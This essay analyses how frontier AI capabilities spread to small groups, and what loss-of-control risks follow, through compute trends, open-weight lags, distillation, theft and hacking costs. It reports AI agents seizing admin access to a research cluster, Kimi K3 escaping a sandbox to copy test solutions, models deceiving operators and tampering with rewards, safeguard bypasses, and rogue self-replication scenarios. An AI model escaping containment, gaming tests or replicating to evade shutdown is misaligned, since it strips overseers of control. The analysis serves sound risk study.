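Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities spread with a simple model. Money buys compute, and compute produces an AI with a certain performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance p. Both functions improve as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. For example, training a model to label photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

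Falling costs let more actors reach any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let every actor, including the one with the biggest budget, get better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The largest developers should therefore discover most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and advance further while others reach their previous level. Some dangerous capabilities could go unrecognised until many people are using a model.

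There are exceptions. Some specialised models could be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a computation one H100 could do at peak speed in little more than a day. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. A lead also matters less where performance has a ceiling. If a model can already give complete and correct instructions for a weapon, a better model adds little, and anyone who reaches that level has the full capability.

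The model also gives a rough estimate of how long catching up takes. Suppose that a capability first needs C operations of training compute, that a smaller actor can afford B, and that the compute needed falls by a factor g each year. After t years the requirement is C/g^t, which equals B when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

| C/B | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
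| 100 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels this figure speculative. A group that rented 1,000 H100s for a month and ran them at 40% of peak performance would have about 10^24 FLOP, or 1/64 as much. The group could match GPT-5 3.8 years after its release if g is 3 (mid-2029), or 1.8 years after if g is 10 (mid-2027).

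The formula assumes the group's compute budget stays the same. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. The computing power a dollar buys has historically doubled about every two years, and at that pace the 6.3 years in the table would fall to 4.8. But H100 rental prices have risen since 2024, so a group that rents this chip has not benefited from falling prices recently.

The formula also assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms. In 2019 OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues note that such knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers. A small group that doesn't hire such staff may have to wait longer than the formula suggests.

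### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

The best-known estimate of g comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* restates it, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 6.3. Bengio and colleagues use a range of 2 to 6, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

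Some recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and gives 16× to 60× per year. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10×, but individual results run from 2× to 400×, and the paper describes the method as unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

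The estimates vary so much because developers rarely disclose their training compute, and because benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Many of the calculations also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. The true rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than one of the standard estimates, according to an objection that the Epoch AI essay takes seriously.

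Much of the measured progress may also be out of reach for anyone with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They replaced newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 at that size. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

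Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped the biggest developers more than small ones. A total gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, which is why the table includes that rate.

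*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports this with a separate experiment. Techniques that had helped large models did nothing for a small one or made it slightly worse. A second group of techniques helped at every size. The most important advances tended to be in the first group, which needs a lot of compute.

A small group can still have enough compute to benefit from the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, while a group with 1,000 H100s gets about 10^24 FLOP in a month. It would miss out only on newer techniques that need still larger scales to help. The study also leaves out most of the gains from better training data, which Epoch AI considers a major cause of recent progress. For a group of this size, a g between 3 and 10 seems a reasonable working range, which implies a lag of about two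 to four years.

### How far behind are open models?

The lags that researchers actually measure are much shorter. Several organisations measured them in 2026, including AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers mathematics, science and programming. The most recent figure, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For the Kimi K3 model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, there is an estimate by a commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

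| Source | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, July | General | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
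| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the variation comes from the statistical method. For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from January to late May and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, an open model could count as having caught up while its score was still slightly lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

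The lag also depends on the type of task. On 70 short hacking tasks set by AISI, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but a long attack is closer to what an uncontrolled AI would have to do.

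Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. An independent 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. CAISI found a similar pattern when it compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a well-known public programming test, but 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's own unpublished test.

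Poor hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Hosting can make open models look worse on other private tests, because testers often run them through outside companies, which sometimes set them up badly.

How far Kimi K3 appears to trail the frontier can depend heavily on the test. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for the model, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest, on 19 of them. On a popular index weighted towards everyday office and programming tasks, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind the frontier. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved the most serious kind of browser break-in in 41 attempts, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. In the simulated network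 attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A lag of about six months is a fair summary for 2026, though it is longer on private tests and long tasks. It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking was lower than its 2025 figure of six to ten months, but Epoch AI's general figure had risen from three months to four. The independent analysis found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since.

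### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements show how old the frontier was when open models reached it, which may be a poor guide to how long today's frontier will stay out of reach. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when it appeared in April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict when open models will match a jump like that. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general capability around the end of December 2026. That would be nearly nine months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range of about six and a half to twelve and a half months.

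The measured lags also run from a model's release or announcement, and the company may have been using the model for months by then. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got a comparable model. Adding that delay to a measured lag of six months would put small groups nine or ten months behind what Anthropic's staff were using. The adjustment will differ between models, and outsiders can't make it for models that a company never releases.

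Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot. The American companies test a model for months before releasing it, and their Chinese competitors use that time to improve their own scores. Slower American releases therefore make the Chinese companies look closer than they are. The gap would actually narrow if the American companies stopped developing new models.

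During this hidden period, a developer can study its model and prepare for others to have similar ones. Anyone else can use the time only if the developer tells them what is coming or gives them early access.

### Why the lag is months and not years

Small groups don't have to wait until they can afford to train a frontier model, because much richer companies train such models and publish the weights. Z.ai, one such company, was worth $65 billion in July 2026, about ten times its value when it listed in January, according to CAISI. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, so its share price mostly reflects expected growth. As long as these companies publish their weights, small groups will trail the frontier by roughly as much as the companies do.

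The companies are also catching up faster than the formula predicts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored almost as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one-eleventh as much as GPT-5. At g = 10, Moonshot should have needed just over a year to close that gap. It took less than six months, which would imply a g of more than 100.

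Efficiency probably isn't improving that fast. The compute figure for GPT-5 could be wrong, and Kimi K2.5 may score lower on private tests than on public ones. Followers also save effort because they can see which approaches worked for the leaders and can train on the leaders' outputs.

A small group might be able to afford Moonshot's final training run. On 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, the run would take about five and a half months, and renting the chips would cost more than $13 million. The group would also need the data, the researchers and the compute for all the earlier experiments. It has little reason to try, since it can download the finished model for free.

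Small groups therefore depend on a few companies continuing to publish their models' weights, and those companies could stop. Epoch AI's data list some of Alibaba's recent models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through Alibaba's own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, though by October Epoch AI counted it as an open-weight model. If every leading company kept its weights private, small groups could still use existing open models, but they would have to wait years for training costs to fall before they had a better one, unless they found another way to get it.

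### Distillation, theft and pooled chips

Distillation is the cheapest way to copy a closed model. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, researchers made a smaller version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's abilities and took about 3% of its training compute. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to distil its models to Chinese developers, although nobody knows how much those developers gained.

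A small group could do the same on a smaller scale by starting with an open model and buying outputs from a better closed one. But it couldn't start until the closed model's developer gave customers access, and it would struggle to collect outputs that the developer's safeguards block. Those safeguards may be one reason copied models do worse at hacking than at ordinary work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results.

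Theft could give an outsider a model that its developer has never released, with no lag. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves. A leading developer's defences can fail badly, as OpenAI's did in July when agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Most small groups would still find it hard to break in and copy several terabytes unnoticed. A state has a better chance, and if its copy leaked, anyone could get the model.

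A thief would then have to run the model. scaling01 reports a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of more than 60 H100s. Renting those on demand would cost about $180,000 a month, which a criminal group could pay to run a single copy.

Groups could also pool their chips and train one model across many sites. To match GPT-5's estimated training compute in three months, they would need about 21,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Split across 100 sites, that is about 210 chips each, an order that might not attract much attention. The run would still cost roughly $150 million. It would also be slower than training in a single data centre, where chips exchange results over very fast connections, unless the software needed to exchange much less.

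Pooling chips helps more as training costs fall. *The Closing Window* (2026), which puts g between 3 and 60, warns that people will eventually be able to train very dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. But as long as good open models are available, adapting one is far easier than pooling chips or breaking into a developer.

### What it takes to run the best open models

Downloading a model is free, but the best open models need more and more hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That is about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100s. A group would need about three such servers, and renting them on demand would cost about $69,000 a month in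 total.

A small group could pay much less by using a company that hosts open models and charges by the token. AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested against. The hosting company could watch what the group was doing and cut it off, whereas a group with its own servers could remove the model's safeguards and run it unobserved.

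Smaller models bring older frontier capabilities to hardware that many people have at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, a gaming computer could run a model at about GPT-5's level by August 2026. The finding is more than a year old and rests on benchmark scores, so the real delay may be longer.

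Training such a model at home is much further off. A gaming card with a peak speed of 10^14 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for a year, would do about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, some 50,000 times less than GPT-5 took. By the formula, the compute requirement would take almost ten years to fall that far at g = 3, and nearly five at g = 10.

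## Could a small group cause a loss of control with a model it downloads?

A small group with an open model could already lose control of an agent, most likely through carelessness. The damage would depend on what the model can do and how much of that needs more compute than the group has.

In early 2025, Andrew Dickson argued in *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open models* that such groups are a concern. He pointed out that nearly all research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs the AI wants to stay in control and takes at least basic precautions. That won't be true of everyone who downloads a model.

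### The labs-only view and its problems

In August 2024 Dickson asked several researchers why they worried so much less about open models than about closed ones inside the large developers. The most common answer was that closed models would stay well ahead, so dangerous behaviour would appear first at a large developer and the world would have time to react. In Dickson's summary, people who hold this view also assume that developers would then stop releasing open models, or that governments would make them stop. He gave four reasons to doubt this.

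He doubted that a company would report a serious problem. Even Anthropic, whose commitments he thought were probably the strongest, had promised to publish safety summaries only for deployed models, not for those still in development. This objection looks weaker now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their own agents in the summer of 2026. But Hugging Face had made the July intrusion public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A company could more easily keep quiet about an incident that harmed nobody outside it.

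Dickson also argued that researchers had no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning. In experiments, models had already deceived their operators and tampered with their own rewards, and experts disagreed about whether this mattered. His point still holds, since whether OpenAI lost control in July depends on which official definition is used.

His third objection was that some developers would keep releasing open models whatever the others found. He argued that one powerful open model creates roughly the same risk as opening every model of its class. He has mostly been right, although two Chinese developers have become more careful. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training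 of Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot could still release a model under that standard if a rival's model already matched its hacking ability.

Finally, Dickson noted that governments had not promised to restrict dangerous open models, and that even a fairly modest California bill had met fierce opposition from the industry. Governments still have not made that promise. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk leave out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In July more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open weights.

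The labs-only view was right that the first serious incidents would happen at large developers, but so far it has been wrong about what would follow, because developers have kept releasing model weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's after a short delay.

### Could governments stop the releases?

Dickson expected global limits on open models to be very hard to pass and enforce. The limits would have to cover every major country, because companies could move their work to any country that stayed out, and one loss of control anywhere could harm everyone. Governments would also have little time to act before open models caught up with closed ones. Dickson used an estimate that open models were about a year behind, but in 2026 the gap was nearer six months.

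Even if developers stopped publishing weights, someone might leak them. In February 2023 Meta shared an early Llama model with selected researchers, and within a week anyone could download it. Dickson compared removing such copies to fighting film piracy, which decades of laws have largely failed to stop. He thought success would require severe penalties and a degree of surveillance that few people would accept, and he did not recommend this approach.

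The piracy comparison is convincing for released models, whose weights people have already downloaded. It is less so for future ones, because very few companies can afford to train a strong open model. To stop the next release, a government would have to persuade or compel a handful of known developers, most of them in China. That would be diplomatically difficult, but it would not require searching private computers.

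### Carelessness, intent and hidden flaws

A small group could lose control of an open model just by setting it up badly. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes a case from the summer of 2026. Frontier Security, an American research company, was testing Kimi K3 in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. The sandbox blocked incoming traffic but let the model send requests out. Kimi K3 detected this, found the test's published solutions online and copied them.

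It didn't harm anyone else's systems, and the case was much milder than OpenAI's. But security professionals made this mistake while running a test. An amateur who gives an agent a bank account, a cloud account and a vague goal would probably leave more gaps and notice less.

Someone could also release an AI on purpose, as Bengio argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match human intelligence. A computer that could learn as well as a person would then surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what its copies learn and read far faster. If it pursued its own goals, and those goals did not include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm. Once the recipe for building such a system became widely available, "one or a few genocidal humans" would be enough to cause that harm.

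Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge amounts of capital and expertise to build and destroy one city or region at a time. Violent people are fairly rare and usually lack the means to kill on a very large scale, but a public recipe for a rogue AI would give them those means.

Somebody would almost certainly try. Dickson recalls that in April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, because the model was far too weak. Bengio said at the time that no existing AI was capable enough for his scenario.

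Bengio's argument also depends on hardware. He worried especially about a future in which many people had access to both the code and the machines to run it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, critics of OpenAI's plan to publish its work expected in 2016 that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone become "their own frontier lab". In practice, improving a model takes far more compute than running one, so a person with one server could tell an open model to wipe out humanity but couldn't turn it into the superintelligence that Bengio had in mind.

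A well-meaning and reasonably careful group might also run a model with an undiscovered flaw. Researchers whom Dickson cites trained a model to write insecure code without telling its users. The model then gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations, including that AI should enslave humans. Anyone who retrains an open model for a narrow purpose could cause something similar without noticing. Many people also use models that strangers have altered. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been retrained to remove their safeguards, and users can't easily find out what else the retraining changed.

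Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can study them more closely than closed ones, and AISI agrees that some safety research needs access to the weights. But access helps only if someone does the research. The main 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measured what the models could do and whether they refused harmful requests. These tests provide little evidence about how the models behave over weeks of unsupervised work.

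Carelessness seems the most likely of the three, because it requires neither malice nor a defective model. An AI that someone deliberately set loose would be more dangerous, since its operator would help it avoid shutdown.

### A released model can gain new abilities

A test at the time of release can miss abilities that a model acquires later. A commenter on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open models* gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. At that time, nobody outside the leading companies knew how to make a model reason at length before answering. In early 2025, researchers published a set of 1,000 worked examples that taught models to do this. Anyone who had kept the Llama weights could then turn them into a reasoning model at very little cost.

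A rough calculation shows how little. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through all 1,000 would take

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1.6 million times less compute than Meta used for the original training. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do it in 17 hours, and renting the chip for that long costs less than $100. The group would need many chips to fit the model in memory, but would need them for a correspondingly shorter time.

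Researchers call this technique elicitation because it draws out ability that the original training had already put into the model. The gains are limited, and the retrained Llama would still be far weaker than a good open model from 2026. Nobody needed it anyway, because DeepSeek's R1 was open and cheaper to run. The example matters because Meta could not have tested for this ability in July 2024, and could not take the weights back by the time the method existed.

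The commenter concluded that people should judge an open release by the compute that went into the model and by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, because both indicate what further training might bring out. Another commenter preferred a fixed limit that would rule out the open release of any model that can survive and copy itself without human help. But a model could be safely below that limit when it is released and above it a year later.

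Developers could instead try to prevent the model from gaining the dangerous ability in the first place. Moonshot tried to do this through filtering. On the company's own hacking benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a version trained without the precautions. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth in hacking skill but did not reverse it. Casper estimates that careful selection of training data makes a model about ten times harder to tamper with. Even so, current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is not much of an obstacle for someone with a server.

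### How good are the safeguards?

In most 2026 tests, closed models refused harmful requests much more reliably than open ones. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks that could have harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. However, GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting attempts to trick it or take over its agents.

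The newest open models refuse more harmful requests, but simple bypasses can defeat their refusals. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks, and with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass.

Some closed models have serious weaknesses too. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the Kimi test, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the companies that run these models can fix the weaknesses, watch for suspicious use and ban customers. AISI points out that the developer of an open model permanently loses all of these options once the weights are public. Even excellent safeguards in GLM-5.2 would have made little difference to someone determined to remove them.

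Criminals have nevertheless used mostly closed models so far, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*. That may be partly because closed models are better and easier to use. It may also be because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. OpenAI discovered that a fraud network in Cambodia was using ChatGPT because it could see the network's conversations, but nobody outside a gang can see what it does with a model on its own server.

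### Hacking for $168

In December 2026 AISI published the clearest evidence yet that a serious attack could need little compute. The evidence came from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Unlike the networks in AISI's earlier tests, this one had strong protections and no planted way in. An agent started with a machine connected to the network but no password, and had to gain administrator control of the company's research systems.

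GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools.

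In early 2025, Leicht agreed with Ord in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that expensive inference would hold back small groups, but he expected this to end as prices fell. OpenAI's best subscription cost $200 a month at the time, and a complete attack on Zero Energy now costs less than that.

The attack also needs little hardware. At Epoch AI's rate of about 40 million GPT-5 tokens a day per H100e, its 73.1 million tokens would take a little under two H100e for a day. GPT-6.2 Astra may well need more compute per token than GPT-5. If it needed ten times as much, one attack would take about 18 H100e for a day. That is still less hardware than the three servers Kimi K3 needs to fit in memory.

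The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also gave the agents access to internal systems that they were supposed to reach by themselves. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that this amounted to starting inside a network that someone had already breached.

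Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real companies' networks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. And an attacker could spend far more than $168 on one target, or have a skilled person guide the agent. The result is probably a poor guide to attacks on banks, but a better one for ordinary businesses.

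Only OpenAI's customers can currently use these models, and OpenAI keeps the safeguards on. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects that open models may reach similar ability in 2027. That fits the usual lag, though it could take longer. In the joint British and American assessment in July, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

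Anyone could then remove the safeguards, so their absence in AISI's test would be the normal condition. At $168 each, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million, which a successful ransomware gang could pay. The gang might not need a large model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, less than half the 750 billion that Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports for its predecessor. If each weight were compressed to half a byte, GLM-5.3 would fit on three or four H100s. Small groups would wait at most a few months for hardware and skills. Defenders' only time to repair their networks would be the period since the closed models appeared.

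A person would be directing most of these attacks, so they would be crimes rather than losses of control. The same hacking skill would matter more in an agent that had escaped its operator's control, because the agent could break into other machines without anyone's help.

### Why biology is harder

Advice on a biological weapon takes even less compute, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps with this work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025, without the usual filters on dangerous biology.

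AI made no significant difference to the main result. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Those with AI got further on average, and 69% of them succeeded at one basic task, compared with 55% of the others. But the models often gave wrong answers on the harder design work, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

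So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn an amateur into a virologist, but they may still have doubled an amateur's chances of success at a single task. Today's models are much better, and a trained biologist might get more out of them than a novice would. The trial is still the best evidence that high scores on biology questions don't translate directly into laboratory skill.

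An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that the poor record of bioterrorists, whose attacks have typically killed nobody, is somewhat reassuring. It argues that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that governments would react to the first deaths. The essay concedes that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a small attack might not come first as a warning. Even if one did, banning an open-weight model afterwards would leave every existing copy in circulation.

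### What a small group could start

The table takes 1,000 H100e as the upper end of what a small group can afford.

| What happens | Compute it takes | Could a small group cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets out of a badly built test environment | One running copy | Yes, with models that anyone can download now |
| An AI gives advice on a weapon | Part of one server | Yes, but laboratory skill is still a major obstacle |
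| An agent breaks into a network like Zero Energy | 2 to 18 H100e for a day | Probably from 2027, if open models catch up |
| Agents attack hundreds of networks a day | Several hundred H100e or more | Yes, if it has millions of dollars to spend |
| An AI rapidly improves itself through research | Probably hundreds of thousands of H100e | Very unlikely on its own chips |
| Agents take over the work of a major company or army | A very large fleet and a trusted position | No |

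The first of these already counts as a loss of control under the looser official definitions, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because the operator or the cloud company can switch off the server. The AI would meet that stricter definition only if it did something irreversible or spread to machines that nobody could easily find.

A weapon could do irreversible damage with hardly any compute, so limiting chips offers little protection against one. It is a much better barrier to self-improvement. A group with 1,000 H100e would probably make progress in AI research at least dozens of times more slowly than OpenAI. A small group could therefore lose control of an AI, but the AI would remain about as capable as the model the group downloaded unless it got many more chips, or better weights, from someone else.

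## Could an AI acting on its own gather enough compute?

An AI that escaped from a small group would begin with few chips or none. To grow, it would have to pay for chips or take them over, run copies of itself on them, and keep some copies running while people tried to shut them down. The fullest early account of this possibility is METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents support themselves and multiply without a human operator.

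METR looked for a decisive barrier to rogue AI agents and found none. They could still fail, because several smaller obstacles could add up to a large one. The analysis uses 10,000 H100 equivalents as a rough threshold for when a population of rogue agents would become dangerous. Its authors disagreed about whether weak agents would ever reach that size.

### How much is 10,000 H100e?

About 10,000 H100e is 0.06% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, and an even smaller share of today's total. At 15 agents per H100e, it could run about 150,000 agents. By Ord's formula, they would need between 13 months and 14 years to match one month of AI research on OpenAI's end-2025 fleet, depending on how much adding researchers speeds up the work.

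An AI that started with one eight-chip server would have to double its fleet a little over ten times to reach 10,000 H100e. That would take less than a year if it doubled every month, and about five years if it doubled every six months.

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, asks whether an AI could steadily earn enough to rent the chips it runs on. If it could earn more than that, it could rent more chips and run more copies of itself, and the number of copies would grow exponentially until something stopped it. If an H100 rents for $3.92 an hour and runs 15 agents, each agent would have to earn about 26 cents an hour to cover the rent.

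A rogue AI would probably lose money on honest work, even if it had the skills to do it. A commenter on Segerie's essay pointed out that companies would be running similar agents legally, and that competition between them would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the chips. A rogue AI would have the same costs plus the expense of hiding. It would have to get its money from crime or use chips it didn't pay for.

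### Would it stay small?

Segerie thought that early versions might be "very dumb" and that people could stop any that caused enough disruption. Segerie was more worried about an AI that could also adapt to avoid shutdown. The copies that were best at surviving and spreading would become the most common, so selection would favour self-preservation whatever goal the AI started with. Segerie gave a 60% chance that this would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

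One critic in the discussion below the essay found the threat unconvincing for any AI short of superintelligence. The critic argued that such an AI would live on the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to remove it. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' AIs with far less compute, and once it spent large sums, it would also have to fool the police. The critic worried much more about the millions of other AIs that people would be giving sensitive work, including AI research.

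Others replied that an AI with good hacking skills could steal the developers' progress instead of matching it. Since then, good open models have been released, so an AI that can accept being about six months behind no longer needs to steal. It could download a newer model to replace itself, but that model might not share its goals, so an AI that cared about its goals would have to retrain the new model or trust it.

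Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat modelling at METR, gave the most careful defence. In a comment in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, Wijk claimed only that AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted effort, much as insurgencies and hacker networks have been. Wijk agreed that people could limit the scale of rogue AIs and that it would be surprising if these AIs could compete with legitimate actors who had many more chips. Wijk did not claim that rogue AIs would get 5% of the world's chips, and expected their position to worsen as the world handled new chips with more care. Wijk also did not claim that the ability to replicate would be enough for a takeover, or even for significant damage.

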